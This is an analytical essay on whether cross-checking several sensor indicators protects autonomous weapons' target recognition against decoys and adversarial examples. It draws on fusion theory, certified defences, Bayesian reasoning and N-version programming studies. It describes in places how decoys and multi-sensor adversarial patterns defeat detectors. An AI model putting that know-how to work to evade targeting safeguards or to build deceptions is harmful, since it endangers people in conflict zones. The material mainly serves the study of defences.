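# Cross-Checking Several Indicators Against Spoofing in Autonomous Targeting

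## How machines recognise targets, and why several indicators are combined

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify military objects, such as tanks, radars or aircraft, in sensor data. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s. Some systems point out likely targets to a human operator, and others let a weapon pick a target and strike it without further orders. An opponent can try to mislead either kind with a dummy vehicle, a disguise, or a pattern that exploits the quirks of a trained model. These are all forms of spoofing, which means deliberately arranging a scene or signal so that the software gives a false result.

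One proposed defence against spoofing is to accept a target only when several pieces of evidence about it agree. For example, the object gives off heat like a running engine, has the outline of a tank, is near other military vehicles, and is on ground that a tank could cross. Each piece of evidence is called an indicator, and testing whether the indicators agree is called a cross-check. The idea makes intuitive sense, but it is much less clear whether it works against someone who knows about the cross-check and prepares for it.

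Weapons that make the final choice of target themselves are already in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system. Ukraine also uses such weapons. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with an employee of a Ukrainian drone-software maker, describes drones that pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on to it and fly into it, with or without a pilot. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units already use one manufacturer's autonomous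 drone.

### From a signal to a decision

A sensor turns light, heat or radio echoes into numbers, and a detector searches those numbers for objects. In modern systems the detector is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. For each candidate object it outputs a location, a label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designers set a threshold, say 0.8, and the system discards every candidate that scores below it. The rest go to a person or another program for a decision.

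If the designers lower the threshold, the system will miss fewer real tanks (false negatives) but will also report more tractors and rocks as tanks (false positives). If they raise it, the reverse happens. No setting eliminates both kinds of error as long as some tractors score higher than some tanks.

A score of 0.95 means that 95 out of 100 such objects are tanks only if somebody has checked the scores against real cases, and only under conditions like those of the check. PAX's *Increasing complexity* (2023), a survey of autonomous weapons by a Dutch peace organisation, points out that these systems match patterns in data against a target profile rather than recognising the object as such. The profile is the set of conditions that triggers force, and anything that fits it counts as a target. A landmine has about the simplest profile possible, a weight above some limit, which a child can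 meet as well as a soldier can.

For decades, the target profiles used by more elaborate weapons were not much richer. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that deployed systems compared sensor readings with stored templates using simple criteria: shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Machine learning for this purpose was still confined to experiments, partly because training data was so scarce. Data is now much less scarce. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that one company will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. That much footage should help a detector cope with mud, smoke and odd viewing angles, but it is less clear that it helps with a deception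 nobody had tried when it was recorded.

An operator may have to approve each attack, may only supervise and be able to call it off, or may have no part in it after launch. Of the 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting that SIPRI counted in 2017, 50 left the decision to attack with an operator. Another 49 could attack without direct human involvement, and most of those defended ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles. In 2023, PAX noted that most weapons with target recognition still had an operator who approved the attack, but that a manufacturer could easily remove this step. The operator's role affects the consequences of a recognition error. Comparing autonomous weapons with software that only advises commanders, SIPRI observes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can immediately lead to someone's death. With advisory software, a human analyst has a chance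 to question bad advice.

### What the sensors measure

A channel is one sensor and the processing that turns its signal into an indicator. Systems that recognise ground vehicles mainly use three kinds of sensor.

An ordinary camera measures reflected light. It shows fine detail of outline, texture and markings, but it needs daylight and reasonably clear air. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, most of which the object itself emits. It works in the dark and is less affected by smoke, but an object's thermal appearance changes with its temperature, its surface, reflected sunlight and the background. The same truck in the same field looks quite different at noon and at midnight, or with the engine off. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, which gives distance, speed and some information about the object's size, shape and material. It works at night and through cloud,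 but it usually gives less fine detail than a camera because its waves are much longer.

Recognition systems can also use context, which is evidence from the surroundings rather than from the vehicle itself. PAX describes software in Ukraine that compares successive images and flags changes such as churned-up earth or large numbers of tyre tracks. These changes suggest that vehicles have been there, and they raise the odds that an ambiguous shape at the end of the tracks is a vehicle. Terrain also provides context, mostly by ruling out targets. For example, an apparent tank in the middle of a lake is probably something else.

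Context often comes from a sensor that is already in use. A single camera image can supply the outline of an object, the vehicles around it and the terrain beneath it. These three indicators share one channel, so anything that blinds or misleads the camera may affect all of them.

### Decoys, concealment and adversarial examples

A decoy is an object made to pass for a target. If it works, the system produces a false positive, and the attacker wastes a weapon or gives away a position. Concealment makes the system miss a real target, which is a false negative. Armies commonly use the two together. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described conspicuous dummy weapons and well-hidden real ones in the same area. Both methods are much older than computers and also work on people. They do not have to be visual.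 Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post near the front because Russian forces were listening.

An adversarial example is a newer kind of deception. It is an input designed to exploit the errors of a trained model, and often it would not deceive a person. For example, a person sees an altered stop sign as a stop sign with marks on it, while the software classifies it as a speed limit sign. Adversarial examples can act as decoys or as concealment, so they can cause either false identifications or missed targets. Unlike a conventional decoy, an adversarial example need not resemble what the model mistakes it for, as long as it pushes the model's score across the threshold.

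How well a deception works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the system's outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the design but not the parameters. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, describes a case in which researchers altered stop signs so that a particular detector would miss them. Against that detector, the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the deception produced the intended error, was 85.6% indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Against a different model, the same signs had a success rate of 85.9% indoors but 40.2% outdoors. An attacker who has to guess at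 the model can therefore still do damage, though less reliably in realistic conditions.

In a military counterpart, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf trained a detector on public video of nine military and civilian vehicles. The vehicles were filmed at ranges of one kilometre and more, in visible light by day and in infrared by day and night. Using full knowledge of the detector, the researchers then computed a faint pattern to lay over every frame. Although they prepared the pattern with vehicles at a single distance, it cut the detector's median performance at the other distances by more than 95%. The pattern was a digital overlay, so an attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream. The researchers did not test physical objects in front of a camera, so the result is weak evidence of what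 an object in a field could achieve.

Van Lier and colleagues call white-box knowledge a worst case, but they list reverse engineering of captured hardware among the ways to get it. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted and readable. Depending on what else was stored on the device, that would give Ukrainian investigators something between grey-box and white-box knowledge. An enemy will sooner or later recover the software from a weapon that flies into its territory and sometimes fails to explode, so it seems prudent to assume an informed opponent.

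### Fusion, and the failures it was built for

Fusion means combining several channels into one judgement, and designers can do it at three levels. At the data level, they merge the raw signals, for instance by aligning a thermal image with a visible one and feeding both to a single detector. At the feature level, each channel first reduces its signal to a compact description, such as edges, hot spots or echo patterns, and a shared model processes the descriptions together. At the decision level, each channel produces its own verdict or score, and a rule combines them, for example by requiring all channels to agree, taking a majority vote or computing a weighted average.

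A cross-check is easiest to see at the decision level, where there are separate verdicts to compare. Data-level or feature-level fusion may produce only one score, from a network that has learned how much weight to give each input. So a weapon with three sensors does not necessarily check one against another. PAX raises a related worry about human control. More sensors allow "a combination of characteristics" to verify a target, but fusing the data makes it harder for the user to know which characteristics would trigger an attack.

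Militaries adopted fusion mainly for accuracy and for reliability in poor conditions, rather than to defeat spoofers. In one of the earliest examples, from the 1970s, the US Navy pooled data on Soviet ship movements because the combined picture was more accurate than any single sensor could give. Aircraft usually carry several sensors so that one still works when conditions make another useless. PAX cites a Chinese drone with a daylight camera that reportedly detects targets at 20 kilometres and an infrared sensor that reaches 18 kilometres, also at night and through fog or smoke. Recognition software needs this natural robustness, since SIPRI reported that false detections rose significantly when the weather worsened or the background became cluttered.

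The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes accidental causes of failure, such as heavy rain, fog or faulty hardware, from deliberate attack, and notes that an adversary can alter the environment itself to cause a misclassification. Fog degrades the camera but has little effect on the radar, and engineers can measure how often that happens and plan for it. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, when early-warning computers reported missile launches after satellites registered sunlight glinting on clouds, was also accidental. An opponent looks for the conditions that do the most harm, and can keep looking after the designers have fixed the last weakness. A system may therefore pass every test in rain, smoke and darkness and still fail under deliberate attack. Modas and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers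 had examined attacks on individual sensors thoroughly, but that the effect on fused signals was "still not studied".

### The argument for requiring agreement

The case for cross-checking as a defence against spoofing comes down to three premises and a conclusion that supporters draw from them.

1. An opponent can spoof any single indicator.
2. If the system requires several indicators to agree, a spoofer must match all of them.
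3. Matching all of them is much harder than matching one.
4. So agreement among the indicators is good evidence that the target is real.

Fairly good evidence already supports the claim that single indicators can be spoofed. Besides the stop signs, Modas and colleagues describe an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In 75% of attempts, false returns made a detector report a nearby vehicle that did not exist. But these results are for particular models and attacks. To say whether an indicator is robust in general, one has to specify what the attacker may do and what counts as success, which requires a definition of robust sensing.

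Whether a spoofer must match every indicator depends on the rule that combines them. "Several indicators agree" could mean that any one indicator can veto a target, that a majority must match, or that their average score must be high, and what a spoofer has to do may differ under each rule.

The case for combining indicators depends mainly on the empirical claim that matching all of them is much harder than matching one. That claim would be doubtful if a single object could deceive several sensors at once. It also depends on how hard it is to fake the right surroundings, and on what complete decoys have cost to build and use in field trials and in war.

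The conclusion also depends on whether the indicators' errors are independent given the object's true identity or tend to occur together, which the premises leave out. Similarly, a second witness who agrees with the first adds nothing if both got their story from the same source.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion covers only false positives, not real targets that fail the check because they are concealed. An object that looks like a tank but is as cold as the field around it might be a dummy or a tank that has been parked since yesterday. The argument doesn't cover that case, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the weapon should hold fire, ask a person or attack anyway.

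## What robust sensing would require

People may mean different things when they call a sensor system robust. An engineer usually means that it stays accurate in rain, or after a knock has shifted the camera. A security specialist may mean only that it has become harder to deceive. In mathematics, robustness is a guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. A cross-check could meet one of these standards and fail the other two, so anyone who claims that it makes recognition robust needs to specify which standard they mean.

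### Average accuracy, attacker cost and guarantees

Average accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers collect or simulate disturbances, run the system on them and count the errors. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) does this for robots that label their surroundings using a camera and lidar. Sensor failures and drifting calibration cut the scores of leading fusion models by 5 to 16 percentage points, and a model that mixes in a damaged channel can do worse than one that uses a single good sensor. The remedy is to estimate how reliable the camera's contribution is at that moment and give it less weight when it is poor. This reduces the loss from a sensor failure from about 5 points to 1.2.

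That helps against accidents, but it does not measure resistance to deliberate attack. A system that errs in one scene out of 1,000 is 99.9% accurate, yet an opponent who can recreate that scene can make it fail every time. Control engineers normally assume that disturbances stay below some size or follow a known probability distribution. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, reject both assumptions because an attacker has no reason to satisfy either.

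The effort an attacker needs depends on the easiest deception that works. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors made a car's lidar detect an object that was not there. A thermal camera aimed at the same spot showed only the temperature of the ground, so deceiving both sensors would take more work. How much more is unclear, and thermal cameras usually have too little resolution to pick out a small or distant mirror. Strengthening one sensor can also weaken another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a fusion model that became easier to attack through one sensor after its designers trained it to resist attacks on another. An attacker will target the weakest sensor, so money spent on the strongest one may not make the system any harder to deceive.

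A guarantee, by contrast, covers every attack in a defined set, so nobody has to predict which one will come. Let x be the input and S(x) the set of everything the attacker could turn it into. A recogniser G is guaranteed at x if G(x′) = G(x) for every x′ in S(x). The guarantee covers nothing outside S(x), so its value depends on what that set contains.

### When only some of the sensors are wrong

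*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives one of the classic guarantees. Its setting is process control, such as a program that reads the temperature of a chemical reactor. Each sensor gives an interval instead of a single number, and a working sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The program therefore returns the smallest interval that covers every point shared by at least n − f intervals.

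Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a vehicle that is 1,010 metres away, and the designer assumes that at most one is wrong (n = 3, f = 1). The program looks for distances that at least two readings share.

| Situation | Reading A (m) | Reading B (m) | Reading C (m) | Fused range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is far off | 980–1,020 | 1,000–1,040 | 1,300–1,340 | 1,000–1,020 |
| C is slightly off | 980–1,020 | 1,000–1,040 | 1,030–1,070 | 1,000–1,040 |
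| B and C are both far off | 980–1,020 | 1,300–1,340 | 1,310–1,350 | 1,310–1,340 |

When C's reading is far off, it overlaps neither of the others, and the program can discard it. When C is only slightly off, B overlaps both A and C, but A and C do not overlap each other, so one of them must be wrong and the program cannot determine which. The fused range still contains the true distance but is less precise than before. When B and C are both far off, the designer's assumption is false. The result is 300 metres out but looks more precise than any single reading, and the program would discard A, the only sensor that was right.

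With Marzullo's method, three sensors are enough to tolerate one failure if the program can recognise an absurdly wide interval as faulty. Otherwise, it takes four to keep the result as precise as a working sensor. If every failure is detectable, all but one of the sensors may fail. The method does not cover yes-or-no verdicts such as "tank" or "not a tank". For those, a majority vote gives the right answer despite f wrong votes if there are at least 2f + 1 voters. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule of this kind in the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which checks an object's shape, material and temperature and attacks if two of the three fit, so it can tolerate only one wrong criterion.

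Fawzi and his co-authors proved a similar limit for systems that change over time. The state of the system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, is a list of numbers x that develops by a known rule, and p sensors measure it:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here A and C are known matrices, y(t) is the list of sensor readings at time t, and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker may add errors of any size, but only to q sensors, and to the same ones throughout. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the true state is recoverable exactly when any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the period of observation.

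To see why, suppose two states, a and b, differ in their effect on only four sensors, and the attacker can falsify two. If a is the true state, the attacker can make two of the four sensors give the readings b would produce. If b is the true state, the attacker can make the other two match a. The readings are identical in both cases, so no computation can tell the states apart. Since there are only p sensors, q must be less than p/2. Almost all systems reach this limit, so they can tolerate one false sensor out of three, or two out of five. Taking readings over more time steps can increase the number of false sensors a system tolerates, but only until there are as many steps as variables in the state.

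The best possible method looks for the smallest set of falsified sensors that would explain the data. In effect, it accepts the majority's readings, so an attacker who controls most of the sensors can make it identify the intact ones as falsified. More recent work has not removed this limit. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the same threshold of one half, and *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a maximum number of attacked sensors and that the same sensors remain under attack.

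This threshold applies to working out the truth. Noticing that something is wrong takes fewer intact channels, because even one may disagree with the rest. With two sensors, noticing is often all that is possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a disagreement between a camera and a radar at a given moment may not reveal which one is unreliable, and suggests also checking whether each is consistent over time. A weapon that held fire at any disagreement could therefore rely on at least one channel not fitting the deception, rather than on most channels being right, though its designers would still need some reason to believe that such a channel would exist.

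### One object, every channel

In the work on state estimation, an attack means taking over a sensor or the link that carries its data. A limit on the number of attacked sensors is then plausible, because the attacker has to break into each one separately, which takes time. Marzullo's limit requires sensors that "fail independently", and he concedes that a set of such sensors may be hard to construct.

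Neither justification applies to a decoy. The optical and thermal cameras and the radar all measure the same object, and the decoy's builder controls that object without taking over any sensors.

Spoofing can succeed even when no sensor is faulty. Marzullo calls a sensor faulty when it behaves contrary to its specification, and a thermal camera that registers a heated dummy as warm is meeting its specification. With no faulty sensors, the guarantee holds and the fused temperature is correct. The error occurs later, when the system infers "tank" from "warm and shaped like a tank", a step the guarantee doesn't cover.

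A designer could instead count a channel as wrong whenever its indicator suggests the wrong identity. Then f is the number of indicators that the decoy matches, which the opponent can strongly influence. An extra sensor helps only if the decoy doesn't match the indicator it measures.

A limit on f might be justified in three ways. First, some property of a real tank might be so hard to fake that nobody would try. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how difficult the attack is, so it needs evidence from trials rather than a proof. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note that the intuitive case for fusion assumes that an attack will not mislead several sensors at the same time, and that successful attacks on fused camera and lidar systems have already refuted that assumption. Second, the system could use a channel that the opponent cannot reach, such as earlier footage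 of the object driving into position, but this fails if the opponent also staged the drive. Third, the system could rely on a secret that the opponent does not have, but this requires a different kind of signal.

### Certified defences for fused models

A certified defence provides a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter a trained model's answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, developed one of the first for models that combine several kinds of input. Their limit is on how many elements are altered, such as pixels in an image or frames in a recording. The proof covers an attacker who knows the model completely and can change up to r₁ elements of one input and r₂ of the other to any value.

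The defence draws many small random samples from both inputs, runs the model on each sample and takes the most common answer. If the attacker has altered only a few elements, most samples contain none of them, so the model's answers on those samples stay the same. The size of the majority determines how many altered elements the result can withstand.

In one test, a model recognised emotions from clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. With eight image frames and eight audio frames altered, the new method guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips, while an older method designed for single inputs guaranteed none. With ten of each altered, the new method also guaranteed none.

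In another test, a model marked the road in a camera image and a matching depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. Each sample kept 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. With those settings, once more than about 30 pixels in each image are altered, more than half of the samples can contain an altered pixel and the proof no longer works. The guarantee therefore covers far fewer altered pixels than the thousands that a nearby vehicle takes up.

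A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer won't change under permitted changes to the input, even if that answer is wrong, so a larger allowance would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues call a prediction stable if no permitted change can alter it, and robust if it is also correct. If a model mistakes a good decoy for a tank, that prediction may still be stable.

Guarantees also weaken when the attacker can alter several channels. *SAGG* (2026) gives a formula for a simple kind of fused classifier. Let Δ be the lead of the top label's score over the runner-up's, and let L be the most a label's score can move per unit of change in one channel's input. If the attacker alters one channel, the label is safe as long as the change is smaller than Δ/(2L). If the attacker alters two equally sensitive channels, the effects can add up, and the safe limit for each falls to Δ/(4L).

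For the same reason, certifying each channel separately is not enough. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, proved that two changes can each stay within the limit for their own input and still break the joint guarantee. They developed a joint certificate for text and images and tested it on a filter for harmful content, using cases in which the picture and the words were harmless separately but harmful together. A defence modelled on MMCert could not certify any of these cases. The new certificate covers small changes to pixels and words, but not changes to objects in front of a sensor.

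COMMIT comes closest to covering a physical change. It deals with the detection of a car by camera and lidar in a driving simulator. The attacker may rotate or move the car by any amount within a set range, which affects both sensors at once. The method repeatedly adds random noise to both inputs and takes the median result. It does this at closely spaced positions across the range and bounds how much the result can change between them. In the best case, the detector was guaranteed to find the car in 100% of the test scenes with rotation. Huang and colleagues also found that fused models could have stronger guarantees than single-sensor models. That supports fusion, but the proof always assumes a real car, so the guarantee rules out one way of missing a vehicle and does not address false vehicles.

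Certification of whole fused systems is still rare. Li and colleagues list only one certified defence for perception with several sensors, MMCert, although they leave out COMMIT. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, finds that certificates fit single perception components best and that certifying fusion end to end remains difficult. Certifying a recogniser against decoys faces a more basic obstacle. A pixel count or an angle defines a clear set of permitted changes, but a certificate against decoys would require defining every object other than a tank that an opponent could build, as the sensors would register it.

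### Signatures anyone can copy and signals that need a key

An object's heat, outline and radar echo are passive signatures, which depend on what the object is made of and what it is doing. Anyone with the means can imitate them. An authenticated signal contains a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so even a perfect copy of the sender's appearance would not help an impostor. The receiver can check the code without being able to forge it. For satellite navigation, Li and colleagues describe a scheme that signs the messages of Galileo, the European system, and another that ties each signal to a precise time slot so that an attacker cannot record a genuine signal and replay it later.

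Hinck and his co-authors propose something similar for hospitals and medical units. A painted red cross is visible only in ordinary light, and a missile guided by radar or heat may not register it. In their design for a fixed site, the hospital continually broadcasts a radar signal with its position and a code. An approaching weapon finds its own position by satellite and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered at that place and whether the code is genuine. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and breaks off the attack when the tag replies. A trusted body would sign the digital certificates behind the codes and could revoke them after misuse. They suggest the International Committee of the Red Cross for this role.

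The design also includes passive recognition, for people who carry no transmitter. Software would identify the wounded or the surrendering by posture, injuries and body temperature. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that fighters could work out what the software looks for and act accordingly. The cryptographic part is much harder to forge, but it has plenty of limits of its own:

- A typical certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, and a passive radio tag holds about one.
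- A weapon may have no connection to the database when it needs one.
- An enemy who jams the signal removes the protection.
- An ambulance has no fixed position to register, and a long-range transmitter would give its location away.
- Governments would have to agree on the system, refit or retire older weapons, and trust one another not to program an override.

A valid certificate also shows only who issued the emblem, not that the building is still just a hospital. A digital emblem would be more tempting to abuse than a painted cross because it could stop an attack automatically. Even a pause for human review would give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down.

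Authentication is difficult to use for target recognition mainly because it depends on a sender who wants to be recognised. Hospitals and friendly aircraft do, and air forces have long used coded radio replies to tell their own aircraft from the enemy's. But no army will help an enemy confirm that its tanks are real. An authenticated signal can therefore rule an object out as a target but cannot confirm that it is one. The absence of a signal proves little, since a hospital's transmitter may be broken or jammed. For people on foot, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag in every handheld weapon and treating anyone without a tag as protected. They accept that this would need the cooperation of every country and every manufacturer, and it would also fail if soldiers removed the tags.

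## Independent evidence and correlated failure

Without an authenticated signal from the target, a weapon can rely only on passive indicators. The confidence justified by several matching indicators depends mainly on whether they tend to be wrong together.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that 1 in every 100 objects a sensor picks out is a real tank, so the odds that any one of them is a tank are 1 to 99. An indicator changes these odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability that a tank matches the indicator divided by the probability that something else does. For example, an indicator that 90% of tanks and 9% of other objects match has a likelihood ratio of 10. By Bayes' theorem, three matches give:

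new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

If each ratio is 10, the first match raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The second raises the probability to about 50%, and the third to about 91%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the indicators are conditionally independent, meaning that, for someone who already knows what the object is, one indicator's error gives no information about another's. Among tractors, for instance, warm ones must be no more likely than cold ones to have a tank's outline. If the second and third indicators only repeat the first, as when three programs read the same thermal image and make the same mistakes, they add nothing and the probability stays at about 9%. In both cases an operator would see only that all three indicators match.

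Several modest indicators are arguably better than one excellent one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker, independent pieces of the same total weight, and favours the ten because any report may be false. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being the opposite of the truth. An observation that would otherwise multiply the odds by ten billion then multiplies them by only about 100, because a false report is far more likely than the coincidence the observation seemed to rule out. Ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 10 each still multiply the odds by about four billion, but only if the reports' chances of being false are independent. If all ten came from a single source with a 1% chance of lying, together they would multiply the odds by only about 100.

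### Decoys that match every indicator

Someone who builds a decoy is in a similar position to that liar. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 objects are tanks. Real tanks always pass all three checks, and ordinary non-targets, such as tractors and rocks, pass all three 0.1% of the time. Without decoys, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the same as three independent indicators with a ratio of 10 each. Now suppose some of the 9,900 non-targets are decoys, which pass all three checks 80% of the time.

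| Decoys among the non-targets | Tanks that pass | Decoys that pass | Other objects that pass | Probability that an object that passes is a tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 79 | 10 | 53% |
| 10% | 100 | 792 | 9 | 11% |

The sensors and software are the same in every row, and only the number of decoys, which the opponent decides, differs. Once more than about one non-target in 800 is a decoy, decoys cause most of the false alarms, and rejecting tractors and rocks more reliably hardly helps. With 1% decoys, never mistaking an ordinary object for a tank would raise the probability that a flagged object is a tank only from 53% to 56%. With 10% decoys, passing all three checks has a likelihood ratio of about 12, so the three together provide little more evidence than one indicator did before.

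The loss occurs even if the indicators' errors are independent within the group of decoys and within the group of ordinary objects. Suppose a decoy matches each indicator about 93% of the time and an ordinary object 10% of the time, which gives the pass rates above. With 1% decoys, the first match has a likelihood ratio of about 9, the second about 6 and the third about 2. After two matches, nearly half of the remaining non-targets are decoys, and most of those will also match the third indicator. An engineer who multiplied three likelihood ratios of 10 would overstate the evidence ninefold.

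A similar problem arises with witnesses. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. A small share of line-ups are flawed, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and in these each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are flawed and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is flawed, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

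More agreement can weaken the case. Witnesses at a fair line-up sometimes disagree, so a long unanimous run is more typical of a biased one. Agreement cannot weaken the case in the tank example, because real tanks there always pass. An actual tank may fail some checks because it is cold or half hidden by trees, whereas the builder of a decoy wants it to match as many indicators as possible. If decoys match more consistently than tanks do, a perfect match across enough indicators becomes a reason for suspicion.

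### The effective number of indicators

Most sets of indicators fall somewhere between full independence and mere repetition. A correlation coefficient r describes how closely two indicators' errors go together, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. Suppose n indicators are equally accurate, each has an error with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation r. The average of their errors then has a variance of

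σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent indicators would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 3 indicators are worth | 10 indicators are worth | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Three indicators with a correlation of 0.6 are thus worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can never raise that above 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion about combining estimates from several dependent sources, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". A new sensor helps more when its errors differ from those of the existing ones. Adding ten more indicators of the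 same kind to those three raises their worth from 1.4 to only 1.6, while adding a single one whose correlation with the others is 0.2 raises it to 1.8.

The formula applies to measurements that a system averages, such as several estimates of an object's length. For yes-or-no results it is only a rough guide, and it is better to count how often two channels fail on the same case. The channels' separate failure rates are compatible with a wide range of joint failure rates. In an experiment in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a visible-light detector missed people in one disguise 61.2% of the time, and a thermal detector missed them 64.4%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss in 0.612 × 0.644, or 39%, of cases.

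They need not be independent. In 1,000 cases the visible-light detector misses 612 times and the thermal detector 644 times, which makes 1,256 misses in all. At least 256 cases must therefore contain two. At most, every visible-light miss is also a thermal miss, which makes 612. So the two detectors could fail together in anything from 26% to 61% of cases. In general, for failure rates a and b:

the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of a and b

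When people wore ordinary clothing, the same two detectors missed them 9.4% and 11.6% of the time, so both missed in at most 9.4% of cases. The disguise therefore raised the joint miss rate from at most 9.4% to at least 26%, whatever the correlation. But these bounds are too wide to show how well a fused system would do, and a designer who multiplies the two rates could understate the risk considerably.

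### Systems built separately can fail together

The success of redundant hardware encouraged engineers to expect failures to be independent. Parts that wear out separately seldom fail at the same moment, so a spare is very useful. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically hold for software, which fails because of design mistakes. Hardware can have shared design faults too. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

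In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program to the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The task resembled target recognition, since each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether they came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

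Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests. A preliminary analysis found that every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so the programmers had not simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers.

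Some of the shared faults were mistakes that a competent person could easily make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the mistakes that others had made.

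The experiment was limited to one task, and the programmers were students who wrote programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Redundancy could still help. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. With three programs, a more affordable number, two that fail together can outvote the third. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what it had done.

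The question has become practical again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people.

### Why some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separate development could lead to shared failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all the systems that designers might build which fail on a particular case x. For a given x, two separately built systems fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Over cases drawn at random, the chance is the average of θ(x)², which Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write out as:

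P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

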